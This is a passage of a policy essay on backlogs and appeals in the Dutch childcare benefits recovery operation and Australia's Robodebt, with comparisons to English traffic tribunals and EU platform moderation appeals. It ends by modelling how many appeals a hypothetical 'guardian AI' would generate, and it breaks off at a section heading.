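The agency still has 12 weeks to decide an objection, or 18 with an extension. Its advisory committee alone took 21 weeks on average in the last four months of 2025, down from 28 in 2024, and that count starts only once the parent's file is complete. A file can run to more than a thousand pages, and staff have to black out certain personal details before they release it. This took 13 weeks on average in 2025. Together, the two steps took about 34 weeks, and the agency still had to make its decision afterwards.

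Many of the objections had merit. The agency agreed at least partly with the parent in 37 per cent of its formal decisions. Nearly half of all closed objections ended without a formal decision, for example because the two sides had settled. Parents who won had usually found a one-off error, either a mistake in the calculation or a year that the agency had not yet assessed.

The state secretary responsible for the recovery operation appoints the members of the advisory committee, so the politician whose agency made the decision also chooses the people who review it. The agency does not have to follow the committee's advice, but usually does. Between September 2025 and March 2026 it departed from the advice to a parent's disadvantage in 24 cases. It does not count departures in parents' favour. The committee issued about 400 pieces of advice in the last four months of 2025, so there is little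 sign that the agency routinely ignores them. These figures don't show whether the appointments affect the advice. Parents who distrust the ministry after what happened to them have an understandable reason to want someone else to appoint the committee.

When MPs asked why it did not enlarge the committee, the government answered that capacity was not the only problem, and that it would first try to prevent objections and deliver files more efficiently. A private contractor had already handled some of the objections from February to September 2025, but computer problems and difficult handovers meant that the work went no faster.

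### Eighteen years for further damages

A separate committee, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade, advises on claims for losses that the full assessment does not cover. It advised on about 550 claims in 2025. About 9,000 parents were waiting for its advice in February 2026, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). At the 2025 rate, the last of them would wait about 16 years. The Council of State estimated 18 years, and the state secretary told MPs that this did not include any later objections and appeals.

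The government therefore opened faster routes. Parents can tell their story to a foundation, Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, or use an online service called MijnHerstel. Both aim for a settlement based on standard amounts for each kind of harm. The 2025 budget assumed 14,000 settlements through the foundation, but the foundation reached just over 1,300, partly because fewer parents than expected had entered this route. According to a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), some parents also waited because the government had repeatedly changed the routes. By July 2026, about 2,300 parents had signed up for MijnHerstel, and about 75 of them had signed a settlement.

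Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation. They then have to make a plausible case that the benefits office caused the losses and that the losses were as large as they claim. Someone who lost a house in 2012 may need to reconstruct their finances from that time, much as the original demands required parents to reconstruct their childcare payments.

In rulings described by Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, one district court warned against splitting up the repair in this way. The court said parents might wait years for their decisions and then spend many more years in court, in separate cases that each covered only part of their recovery.

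### How courts tried to force a decision

Dutch law offers a remedy against late decisions. Van den Bosch and Bruggeman (2024), in *Hersteloperatie toeslagen*, reproduce and comment on a ruling in which the Council of State explains how it works. The parent first notifies the agency that it is late. If the agency still has not decided after two weeks, the parent can go to the district court. The court sets a new deadline, with a penalty payment (*dwangsom*) for every day the agency overruns it, but does not examine the claim itself. A common rate was €100 a day, up to €15,000. The new deadline is normally two weeks, though in special cases the court can choose a different one, which should be neither needlessly long nor unrealistically short.

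By the end of 2025, parents had sent 52,163 notices under this remedy, and the agency had paid more than €59 million in penalties in response. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79 per cent.

The remedy also created work for the agency. In the last four months of 2025 it closed about 460 objections a month, but received about 450 new ones and about 460 appeals over late decisions of all kinds. Engwirda (2025), writing in a law journal, concluded that the time spent on these notices and appeals only made the backlog larger. By then the government had budgeted €157 million for the penalties arising from the court cases.

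Court deadlines also changed whose case came first. The agency's principle was to handle cases in order of arrival, but a parent with a court order could move ahead of one who had waited longer without suing. In April 2023 the district court of Midden-Nederland decided that this had to stop. It argued that speeding up individual cases took time from substantive work, disadvantaged other parents, and would eventually make the appeals ineffective. It therefore set the same deadline, 1 July 2024, in all such cases. In a passage quoted in Tweede Kamer (2023), the court explained that the remedy could help the person who sued but could not speed up the operation as a whole.

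The Rotterdam court disagreed. It thought a 12-week deadline worked well enough, and doubted that longer deadlines would get cases handled in order of arrival again. In August 2023 the Council of State also chose about 12 weeks. It noted that the limits in the recovery law had clearly been unachievable from the day the law took effect, and that parliament had still not wanted to change them. It said that fixing this was up to the legislature, and that in the meantime judges had to use the law as it stood to protect the parents who came to them.

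The cap weakened the penalty. At €100 a day, the agency owes the full €15,000 after 150 days, and further delay costs it nothing unless the parent sues again. In a case before Rechtbank Gelderland (2024), a man objected in May 2022 and obtained a court deadline in March 2023, but in October 2024 the court was ruling on his second repeat appeal. Advocatie reports a concern that some parents were abusing the system by filing as many as four appeals over a single objection, each worth up to another €15,000. Some parents may well have sued for the money, but the agency owed it only if it missed another deadline, and a parent without a decision had no other way to press for one.

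The courts of Rotterdam and Midden-Nederland later moved to a deadline of 40 weeks, with a penalty of €50 for each day past it. In 2025 the Council of State settled on 60 weeks and €100 a day.

### The Council gives up on penalties

On 3 June 2026 the Council of State ruled that, for the coming year, courts should set the penalty at zero when the agency is late with a decision on further damages. According to Rechtspraak's *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (2026), the judiciary's newsletter on administrative law, it did so because decision-making on these claims had become completely stuck. The Council also found that the faster settlement routes were hard to reconcile with the purpose of the recovery law. Judges had to return to the standard deadline of two weeks, although nobody expected the agency to meet it. A parent could therefore still get a ruling that the agency was breaking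 the law, but would receive no penalty payment if the delay continued.

On 9 June, MPs questioned Palmen about the ruling, as recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. Doğukan Ergin of the party DENK asked what legal protection people had left if even a judge could not make the government act. Another MP, Henk Vermeer, pointed out that people who live permanently in holiday homes still have to pay penalties to the government, even though they cannot find anywhere else to live. Palmen called the ruling painful and said that dropping the penalties would leave more room for work on the cases themselves. In a letter the next month, she conceded that the system had been unable to cope with such large numbers and had therefore not complied with the law.

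The Midden-Nederland court declined to follow the Council. On 27 July 2026 it set a deadline of 118 weeks from the date of the application, 66 weeks longer than the 52 the law allows, with a penalty of €50 for each day the agency is late, up to €15,000. The court reasoned that a penalty can still be an effective incentive if the deadline is not unrealistically short, according to the July issue of the Rechtspraak newsletter. A month later the Gelderland court also continued to impose penalties (*Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken*, Nieuws.nl, 2026).

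On 2 December, the Council announced in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026) that no realistic deadline could be set for these decisions and that it would keep the deadline at two weeks.

Some evidence supports the district courts' view. Palmen reports that the agency met most court deadlines for full assessments, where it had added staff, but not those for objections or further damages. Penalties may therefore work when an agency can speed up. The Council has the stronger case on damages claims, because a committee that issues 550 pieces of advice a year cannot deal with 9,000 parents in 118 weeks, whatever the penalty. The district courts' deadline is realistic only if most parents leave that queue for the faster routes, or if few sue.

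### Fast decisions and their errors

The quick test got money to many parents early, but it missed many others. The agency later recognised 14,805 parents whom it had turned down at this stage, about a third of all recognised victims. Palmen explains that the full assessment allowed more time, used more information and gave parents more room to tell their story.

The published totals also give a rough error rate for the quick test. About 29,000 parents passed it, which leaves some 40,000 who did not. Most of those who failed went on to a full assessment, and about four in ten of those assessed turned out to be victims. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing the quick test. If they were victims as often as those who continued, more than 2,000 of them missed out on at least €30,000. The real number is probably lower, because people with weak claims had more reason to stop.

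By March 2026, only 92 parents had won recognition as victims by objecting after a full assessment had turned them down. This suggests that full assessments seldom missed victims, although about 2,200 objections about victim status were still open at the end of 2025.

Parents who were wrongly compensated are harder to count. Some passed the quick test, but the full assessment found that they were not victims. Engwirda notes that they keep the €30,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. That would be almost half of all recognised parents and, at €30,000 each, at least €600 million.

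The dispute is about parents who had supposedly not answered the tax authority's letters. If the agency could not show that it had written to a parent before cutting the benefit to zero, that could count as stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, which was grounds for recognising the parent as a victim. Records of outgoing post could prove that the letters were sent. The Dutch finance ministry told NRC that its report was incorrect and incomplete. The ministry argued that the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent responded, and that many parents had several grounds for recognition. The only way to find out would be to repeat the full assessments, which Palmen refused to do. The state had promised parents that they would not have to pay the money back.

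The ministry is right that a record of a letter does not settle whether someone was treated fairly. In the CAF 11 case, the letters to parents did not even specify which documents were missing. But this does not show that NRC's figure is wrong, and the ministry has not offered one of its own. It could re-examine a random sample of a few hundred files and guarantee that nobody in the sample would lose money. That would give a usable estimate without reopening the whole operation.

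The agency gave parents the benefit of the doubt when records were missing, whereas the old benefits office had held every gap against them. Both rules produce errors when the evidence is poor. Wrongly recognising a parent costs the state €30,000 or more, but a wrongly rejected parent may lose a home, so there is a good argument for preferring the first error.

### The position in December 2026

The government still aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. By June 2026 it had received more than 20,000 claims for further damages, and it expects about 26,000 in all. The foundation was then working on about 7,250 of these claims but aimed for only 4,620 settlements in all of 2026. Parents in the old committee's queue who had not chosen a new route were due to move to MijnHerstel in September.

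The number of claimants may also grow. In a judgment published on 25 November, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of a parent affected by the scandal. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about it on 3 December. By the end of 2025, the recovery operation had recognised 122,715 children and paid them an average of about €7,000 each. If higher courts uphold the judgment and many of these children claim damages individually, they will outnumber all the parents who have applied so far.

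The government expects the whole operation to cost about €11.3 billion. It had spent €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including just over €1.7 billion on compensation through the quick test and the full assessment. The programme also covers payments to children, parents' debts and further damages.

### Why Australia could repay in bulk

The Australian government began refunding Robodebt payments in July 2020, eight months after it stopped relying on averaging. It cancelled the debts in full, so its staff only had to know which debts had used averaging and how much each person had paid. Some people who had in fact been overpaid benefits also got refunds. The government accepted this error, which was fairly cheap because it had collected about A$2,000 per person on average, far less than a typical Dutch repayment demand.

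Compensation for the harm itself took longer. The *Prygodicz* class action added A$112 million in 2021, or roughly A$260 before legal costs for each of the 433,000 people who had received an unlawful demand. The court could approve one sum for the whole group without trying each person's losses separately. The Royal Commission then uncovered more about what officials had known, and the lawyers went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. That settlement had about 125,000 claimants in late 2026.

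The Australian refunds were much easier because the debts shared the same error. The Dutch cases shared an error too, the all-or-nothing rule, but removing it still left receipts to check. The Dutch state also asked whether the benefits office had been biased against a parent, which was harder to answer. To decide, the agency considered whether officials had stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, failed to ask for missing ones, or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity. These questions concern how officials behaved ten or more years ago, and the answers can differ from year to year for the same parent.

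The Dutch could still have done more in bulk. After all the assessments, about 60 per cent of the recognised parents (26,532) received no more than the €30,000 minimum. Many of them already had that money from the quick test, so the full assessment gave them an explanation and an apology but no extra payment. Only 3,337 parents took the €30,000 and declined a full assessment. If the agency had first assessed the people it had turned down and those who asked for more, it could have found many of the 14,805 missed victims sooner.

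## Was a shortage of appeal capacity the cause?

The Dutch recovery operation could not decide objections as fast as parents sent them in. A similar shortage is a less likely cause of the original scandals, because few cases reached the reviewers, even though both agencies issued far more demands than any tribunal could have heard. Rulings on income averaging made up about 0.6 per cent of the roughly 13,000 decisions the AAT made each year, and childcare benefit cases made up just over 1 per cent of the Council of State's caseload. A small model shows how reviewers can keep up with their work while most errors go uncorrected.

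### A model of appeals

Suppose an agency makes D decisions a year and a share e of them are wrong. Of the people with a wrong decision, a share p appeal. Some people with a correct decision appeal too, perhaps because they dislike the law or want to put off paying, and q is their share. The reviewers can decide C appeals a year. The number of appeals is then

D(ep + (1 − e)q),

and a backlog grows whenever this exceeds C. The number of wrong decisions that nobody challenges is

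De(1 − p).

The second formula does not contain C. Extra reviewers shorten the wait for people who appeal but don't help people who never appeal.

In a hypothetical system, 40 per cent of 100,000 decisions are wrong. Five per cent of people with a wrong decision appeal, as do 1 per cent of people with a correct one, and the tribunal can decide 3,000 cases a year. It receives 40,000 × 0.05 = 2,000 justified appeals and 60,000 × 0.01 = 600 unjustified ones, or 2,600 in total, so there is no queue. If the tribunal makes no mistakes, 77 per cent of appellants win. It looks punctual and effective, but 38,000 wrong decisions stand because nobody appealed against them.

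The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these numbers at a time. It assumes that the tribunal takes cases in random order and always decides them correctly.

| Scenario | Appeals in the year | Still waiting at the end | Wrong decisions still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,600 | 0 | 38,000 |
| Ten times the capacity | 2,600 | 0 | 38,000 |
| Half of the people with a wrong decision appeal | 20,600 | 17,600 | about 37,100 |
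| Half appeal, and capacity is ten times as large | 20,600 | 0 | 20,000 |
| One ruling corrects every like case; three quarters of the errors are shared | up to 2,600 | 0 | 9,500 |
| One ruling corrects every like case; all the errors are shared | up to 2,600 | 0 | 0 |

Persuading more people to appeal achieves almost nothing in the first year unless the tribunal also grows. In the starting case, capacity runs out once more than 6 per cent of the people with a wrong decision appeal, because 40,000 × 0.06 + 600 = 3,000. So a tribunal can be far too small for the number of errors and still have no queue, as long as most people with a wrong decision don't appeal.

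Applying a ruling to everyone affected by the same error corrects many more cases. If all 40,000 errors come from one bad formula, a single successful appeal is enough to correct them all, and p only affects how soon a suitable case arises. Such a ruling doesn't correct one-off errors, and in the scenario with 10,000 of them, 9,500 of the people affected don't appeal.

Review can therefore fail because people who received a wrong decision don't appeal, because the agency doesn't apply a ruling to others in the same position, or because appeals arrive faster than reviewers can decide them. Adding reviewers directly helps only with the third problem.

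The model treats p and C as independent, but a slow tribunal probably discourages people from appealing, so a short queue may partly result from earlier delays. The model also assumes that reviewers recognise wrong decisions, which the highest Dutch court failed to do for years.

### Which failure dominated in each country

Few people appealed in Robodebt, but the department's failure to apply the tribunal's rulings to anyone else did more harm. The few appeals that reached the tribunal had produced a correct ruling on the law by March 2017, and about four fifths of the scheme's reviews belonged to phases that began that year or later, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

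More appeals would have helped less than applying that ruling to everyone. If half of the 433,000 people had appealed, the tribunal would have needed more than 16 years to hear their cases. That many appeals might have forced the government to act sooner, but the remedy would then have been a general decision to drop the debts, which the government could have made after its first loss.

In the Dutch CAF 11 case, three quarters of the parents objected, and the benefits office soon fell far behind, as the model predicts when p is high and capacity is small. But the all-or-nothing rule lasted because the Council of State approved it, which is not one of the model's three failures. The Council's rulings did have a general effect, which was to spread the error to other cases.

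After the court dropped the rule in 2019, the main problem became the queue of cases, because the recovery operation promised everyone who applied an individual assessment. A ruling that applies generally can create such a queue when someone has to read a file to correct each case.

### Ten times as many tribunal members

With ten times as many members, the AAT could have decided about 130,000 cases a year, enough to hear appeals from all 433,000 people in under four years. But the extra members would have had little to do unless many more people appealed. If the department had sent every debt to the tribunal automatically, members would have held hundreds of thousands of hearings on the same point of law.

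Ten times as many judges at the Council of State would mainly have rejected parents' appeals sooner, because they would have applied a rule that the court had twice debated at length and kept. They could also have given each family more than the usual 30 minutes, and longer hearings might have made the harm harder to overlook.

More staff helped with the CAF 11 objections, and setting up the special team two years earlier could have spared many parents a long wait. Extra capacity would help most in the recovery operation. At ten times its 2025 output, the damages committee could deal with its 9,000 waiting parents in less than two years instead of about 16.

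| Phase | Main reason errors lasted | Effect of ten times as many reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | The department did not apply rulings to others | Very small |
| CAF 11 objections, 2014–2016 | Queue | Decisions many months earlier |
| Dutch court cases, 2011–2019 | The highest court accepted the rule | Faster rejections, perhaps fuller hearings |
| Dutch recovery operation, since 2020 | Queue | Years off the longest waits |

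### Rival explanations

The Australian government that took office in 2022 blames Robodebt on its predecessor's political choices. Its response to the Royal Commission describes the scheme as "not an innocent mistake". It cites the commission's finding that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that ministers then chose to "double down" and attack their critics in the media. In December 2016 the minister in charge, Alan Tudge, had gone on national television and told people with debts, "We will find you, we will track you down", and that they might end up in prison.

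This is one party's account of its opponents, and former ministers dispute it. They maintain that the government stopped the programme when it learned of the problems. That is roughly true if the government learned of them from the Solicitor-General's opinion of September 2019, since it stopped relying solely on averaging two months later. The claim is hard to defend for the nearly three years before the opinion, when tribunal rulings, critical lawyers and public complaints all pointed to the same error. The response's claim that the scheme stopped because the Federal Court found it unlawful is also too simple, since the government announced the change shortly before the court's orders.

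Political will explains well why the department did not apply the rulings to other people. Commissioner Holmes wrote that preventing another Robodebt "will depend on the will of the government of the day". If she is right, a larger tribunal would have been a weak safeguard, because the government could have kept complying with each ruling while continuing the scheme.

Legal doctrine is a stronger explanation in the Netherlands, where the highest court upheld the rule, than in Australia, where many tribunal members interpreted the law correctly but had little effect on the scheme. Sound legal doctrine was necessary in both countries, but it was not enough.

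A third explanation is that officials and politicians distrusted people who claimed benefits. The Tweede Kamer inquiry made this one of its main findings and saw no sign of such a harsh approach to other kinds of fraud. Its members found it painful that the state had been so strict with the people who needed it most. In Australia, the commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule and remarked that ministers had given a very different impression over the years.

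Distrust raises e, because an agency that expects fraud treats a missing receipt as proof of it. It also lowers p, because people have to prove their innocence with papers they may no longer have. But distrust is too broad an explanation to account for when the errors ended. It was common in both countries, yet the errors ended after a lawsuit in one and a change in the case law in the other.

Officials were the most likely to mention overload. Elizabeth Bundy cited it to explain why her branch had not read the tribunal's rulings, and the Dutch benefits office pointed to an unexpected number of objections. Neither inquiry treated it as the main cause. None of the Dutch inquiry's six principal conclusions concerns a shortage of judges or reviewers. The closest is its criticism of budget cuts, which politicians had wrongly assumed agencies could absorb without harm to the public. The inquiry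 also found that lawmakers had restricted how people could enforce their rights, which would lower the number of appeals.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme point the same way. The commission asked the Department of Social Services to bring every significant tribunal decision to its secretary's attention, and wanted the AAT's successor to publish first-tier social security decisions that involve important points of law. It did not ask for more tribunal members, although it did ask for extra help elsewhere, such as more social workers, more face-to-face support for vulnerable people and proper resources for the office that coordinates the government's legal services.

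Those requests suggest a better version of the overload argument. Both countries had too few people, such as well-informed phone staff and subsidised lawyers, who could help someone understand and challenge a demand. That shortage kept p low, which also kept the tribunals' queues short.

### Research on mass adjudication

American legal scholars have studied the same problem in systems that decide millions of cases. Much of their debate starts from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1970 that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. The theory behind the ruling was that decisions become more accurate when people can see the evidence against them, answer it and appeal.

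The law professor Jerry Mashaw doubted that this was enough. In a 1974 article he argued that due process also had a "management side", meaning that agencies have to design, monitor and keep improving how they decide cases. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of American disability benefits, developed the argument that accuracy depends heavily on how an agency runs its own work. In the model, better management lowers e, which helps people whether or not they appeal.

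In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) apply Mashaw's criticism to ordinary civil courts. In the typical American civil case, they write, a bank, debt buyer, landlord or government agency with a lawyer now sues a person without one. The defendants have the right to notice, a hearing and an appeal, but millions of them cannot make real use of these rights. Many lose by default because they never respond. *The New Due Process* treats this inability, more than any lack of formal rights, as the central problem, and connects it with wrongful evictions and wage seizures.

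Marcus and colleagues propose a remedy that would give judges more to do. They draw on *Turner v. Rogers*, a 2011 case about a father who faced jail for unpaid child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a lawyer, but that the state had to provide other safeguards, such as asking him whether he could pay. A judge who asks the right question can find an error that the person did not know how to raise. This helps less with people who never respond, because defendants still have to come to court.

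Checking decisions inside the agency avoids that limit, because a supervisor can pick cases that nobody has challenged. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) evaluated one such programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over American veterans' benefits. The board selected draft decisions at random, and a team of experienced lawyers corrected their legal errors before the decisions went out. The random selection allowed a fair comparison of checked and unchecked cases, using records of more than 500,000 decisions.

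The checked cases did no better when veterans took them to court. The programme was meant to reduce appeals and the number of cases courts sent back, but it did neither. Ames and colleagues conclude that the board used it to reassure Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy. The evidence is strong, but it covers only one programme, and one of the researchers, who had run the board's quality office, designed a pilot for a better version. It shows that an agency can run a quality check for years without improving its decisions, though it does not refute Mashaw's argument that management matters. The researchers recommend combining court review, outside oversight and internal management.

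### A system where appeals may have kept up

Robodebt and the childcare scandal are famous because review failed, so they cannot show how often review fails. They may give a misleading picture of why it fails, because successful systems may also have low appeal rates and rulings that bind only the parties. A fairer test needs a system that issues penalties in bulk and has a working appeals body.

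English traffic penalties are a reasonable candidate. Councils use cameras to enforce bus lanes, clean air zones and bans on driving down certain streets, and send the vehicle's keeper a penalty charge notice. (Parking penalties often come from an officer on the street.) A driver can first object to the council and, if it rejects the objection, appeal for free to an independent adjudicator, who is a lawyer.

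In Wales and in England outside London, the adjudicators seem to keep up. According to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), they registered 24,357 appeals and determined 21,514. The tribunal says it has no backlog. It closed 34 per cent of cases within two weeks and 72 per cent within four. Its chief adjudicator and 21 part-time colleagues decided an average of about 980 cases each. When 30 more councils began to enforce moving traffic rules, appeals about those rules rose from 852 to 1,963, and the tribunal determined 1,850 in the year.

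Adjudicators can work this fast partly because councils often don't contest appeals. Drivers won 7,152 appeals, and in 4,831 (68 per cent) the council did not contest the case. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal explains that drivers often send new evidence with their appeal, such as proof that they had sold the car. When councils did contest an appeal, drivers won about one in five. So an appeal often works by making the council look at the file again.

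London has had more trouble keeping up with appeals. London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that its adjudicators registered 48,484 appeals in 2024–25 and determined 43,193. Part of the gap is timing, since each side needs a few weeks to prepare. But the tribunal admits that its backlog was longer than in previous years, and it appointed 18 new adjudicators and introduced video hearings to reduce it. This was an ordinary capacity problem, and recruitment was a sensible response.

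The boroughs and other London authorities issued 9,462,185 penalties that year (Moran 2025, *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*). An estimated 0.5 per cent of them led to an appeal. London Councils, which represents the boroughs, put the 2020/21 rate at around 0.6 per cent. If the rate were 2 per cent, the tribunal would receive about 189,000 cases, more than four times the number it decided in 2024–25.

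The short appeal queues outside London therefore do not show that review finds most wrong penalties. If 2 per cent of London's penalties were wrong, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about 189,000 penalties. Drivers won 19,625 appeals, about a tenth of that number. Councils cancel other penalties at the objection stage, and many drivers who pay without objecting did break the rules. But paying quickly usually halves the penalty, which gives even an innocent driver a reason to pay.

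The comparison also calls for caution because a traffic penalty in England is much smaller than a Dutch repayment demand and usually concerns one event that the council has on film. The adjudicator does not have to reconstruct a year of wages or childcare bills. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal also says its adjudicators have no discretion to consider mitigating circumstances, so a harsh rule stays harsh on appeal, as the all-or-nothing rule did.

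Individual rulings have limited effects in London too. One adjudicator's decision does not bind other adjudicators, although the tribunal publishes every decision, which the AAT did not do at its first tier. London councils left 11,105 appeals uncontested in 2024–25, often without giving a reason. London Tribunals asks councils to give their reasons so that drivers can tell whether a council would contest a similar case in future.

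### The unlawful schemes in Croydon

An error common to many fines in the London borough of Croydon tested this system. The council had made six low traffic neighbourhoods permanent in March 2024, using cameras to fine drivers who entered closed streets. In 2026 a High Court judge quashed all six schemes. He held that the council had introduced them for the illegitimate purpose of raising revenue, as Local Government Lawyer reports in *High Court quashes low traffic neighbourhood schemes made permanent by London borough*.

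A year of individual objections and appeals cancelled far fewer penalties than the one court case about the schemes themselves made refundable. Croydon Council's *TMA Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2026) list 33,978 formal objections to penalties of all kinds across the borough that year. The council cancelled 771 of those penalties, and 119 appeals to the adjudicators succeeded. On Parsons Mead, one of the six streets, the council issued 40,123 penalties in the same year.

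The ruling had a general effect, but it concerned only the decision to make the schemes permanent, so the council treats penalties from when they were temporary as valid. Drivers with later penalties have to claim their refunds. Croydon Council's claims page, *Croydon low traffic neighbourhoods (LTNs) penalty refund request*, says automatic refunds are impossible because staff must check each driver's address, bank details and vehicle.

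By 31 October, nearly eight months after the ruling, the council had received 12,182 claims and approved 7,113. It had repaid about £615,000 of an estimated £7.2 million, according to a local news article, *Perry sitting on £6.5m of drivers’ cash from unlawful LTN fines* (Downes, 2026). The average refund was about £86, so £7.2 million corresponds to some 83,000 paid penalties, of which only about 15 per cent had led to a claim.

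Downes suspects that the council is going slowly on purpose to keep the money. His figures also fit a simpler explanation, that most drivers have not applied and staff are behind with those who have. One driver learned in March that they were eligible, then spent months phoning and complaining because they had cancelled the card they paid with. By the end of August they still had no refund, and the council had told them that its complaints procedure did not cover such penalties. The council has good reason to ask drivers for their bank details, because it needs to check them, but it could write to everyone who paid instead of waiting for them to apply.

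## What do the two cases predict for appeals against a guardian AI?

No AI polices the whole world, but large online platforms already enforce rules on billions of people, often automatically. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law that has applied in full since February 2024, they must report their decisions and let users challenge them. Most of these decisions harm people far less than a Dutch repayment demand did, but the reported figures are still the best evidence of how many disputes automated enforcement creates at this scale and how few of them outsiders review.

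### Appeals against online platforms

Platforms must file a record of each moderation decision that affects users in the EU. Over a recent 180-day period, 367 platforms filed 3.80 billion records, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. About 43 per cent of the decisions were fully automated, or roughly 9 million a day. Many concern shopping rather than speech. Google Shopping alone can delist hundreds of millions of products in a month (Maynard, *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*). Eight large social media platforms filed about 630 million records for the second half of 2025, or 3.4 million a day (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

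A user who disagrees can complain to the platform, which reviews its own decision. The user can then go to an independent out-of-court body, which is free or nearly free. People who use Facebook, Instagram or Threads can also appeal to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up and funds. The table combines Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' own reports, with worldwide totals from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

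| Stage | Cases received | Cases decided | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform, July–December 2025 | at least 63 million | 45.3 million with a published outcome | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court body, July–December 2025 | 14,989 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Oversight Board, 2024 | 558,235 | 65 | not given |

Internal review corrects many decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million appeals to platforms since the law took effect, and the platforms upheld 30 per cent of those appeals. Courts could not have handled nearly that many. The quality of internal review is more doubtful, because when the consultancy KPMG compared audits of the platforms, internal complaint handling was among the duties that had drawn the most negative opinions from auditors.

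Hardly anyone takes a complaint further after a platform decides it, with only one out-of-court dispute for roughly every 3,000 complaints decided. Hughes (2026), who runs one of the out-of-court dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, recalls in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that most people in the EU did not know these bodies existed when they opened in 2024.

Most of the 85.5 per cent success rate at this stage probably comes from platforms that did not take part. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed post and can decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions were made by default, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it saw the content. Decisions took 65 days on average.

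These decisions do not bind the platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok followed the recommendations of User Rights, a Berlin dispute body, close to 90 per cent of the time, while Meta's platforms did so about 13 per cent of the time. User Rights employs two of the article's authors. A user who wins by default against a platform that ignores the result is in much the same position as a Dutch parent with a court ruling that the agency is late.

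The Oversight Board decided one case for every 8,600 appeals it received in 2024. It admits that it "cannot hear every appeal" and picks cases that could affect many users. That is a sensible use of 65 decisions, provided Meta applies them widely. But the Board can take years to reach a subject. It had received complaints about disabled accounts since 2020, SMEX reports, but did not publish a decision on one until June 2026. Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* reports that the Board upheld that ban, on an account that had threatened a journalist, but raised concerns about due process.

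### Eight million restrictions a day

Suppose a guardian AI restricts something 8 million times a day, about once for every thousand people alive. It might refuse an order for laboratory chemicals, block a file or lock a door. Suppose also that 99.9 per cent of these restrictions are right, which leaves 8,000 wrong ones. If 10 per cent of the people with a wrong restriction appeal, and 1 per cent of everyone else, the number of appeals each day is

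8,000 × 0.10 + 7,992,000 × 0.01 = 800 + 79,920 = 80,720.

That is about 29 million a year, and only one in a hundred is well founded. Another 7,200 wrong restrictions a day go unchallenged.

The guardian's reviewers would receive as many appeals every four hours as the AAT decided in a year (about 13,000). If each reviewer decided about 980 cases a year, the average for English traffic adjudicators, the system would need 30,000 reviewers, and a traffic case is much simpler than an accusation of weapons research.

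These inputs are informed guesses. Eight million is close to the number of fully automated decisions that platforms already take each day in the EU. An appeal rate of 10 per cent lies between the very low rate in Robodebt and the three quarters of parents who objected in the CAF 11 case. The result depends most on the assumption that 1 per cent of rightly restricted people appeal, because so many people are rightly restricted. The next table keeps both appeal rates fixed and changes only the guardian's accuracy.

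| Restrictions that are right | Wrong restrictions a day | Appeals a day | Appeals that are well founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800,000 | 152,000 | 53% |
| 99% | 80,000 | 87,200 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 8,000 | 80,720 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 800 | 80,072 | 0.1% |

Raising the guardian's accuracy from 99 to 99.99 per cent cuts its errors a hundredfold but reduces appeals by only 8 per cent. Almost all the remaining appeals come from people it was right to stop, so reviewers have nearly as much work as before, with far fewer mistakes to find.

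This would change how reviewers read a file. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a reviewer who decides 980 appeals a year would see about ten valid ones, and could reject every appeal unread and still be right 99 per cent of the time. In Australia, by contrast, most challenges to averaging succeeded, which gave tribunal members reason to suspect the method.

Diligent reviewers would also have trouble. Suppose they recognise 95 per cent of the wrong restrictions and mistakenly lift 5 per cent of the right ones. Each day they would lift 760 wrong restrictions and 3,996 justified ones, so about five out of six successful appeals would release something the guardian had correctly stopped. Whoever runs the system would then have good reason to tell reviewers to be stricter, and some of the 760 appeals that should succeed would fail.

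An obvious response is to discourage hopeless appeals. Platforms can suspend users who keep filing unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, nearly all at YouTube. The suspensions presumably shorten the queue, but they also give people with good cases who don't understand the procedure well another reason not to appeal.

The two scandals and the platform figures together support five predictions about a system of this kind.

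### Silence will pass for accuracy

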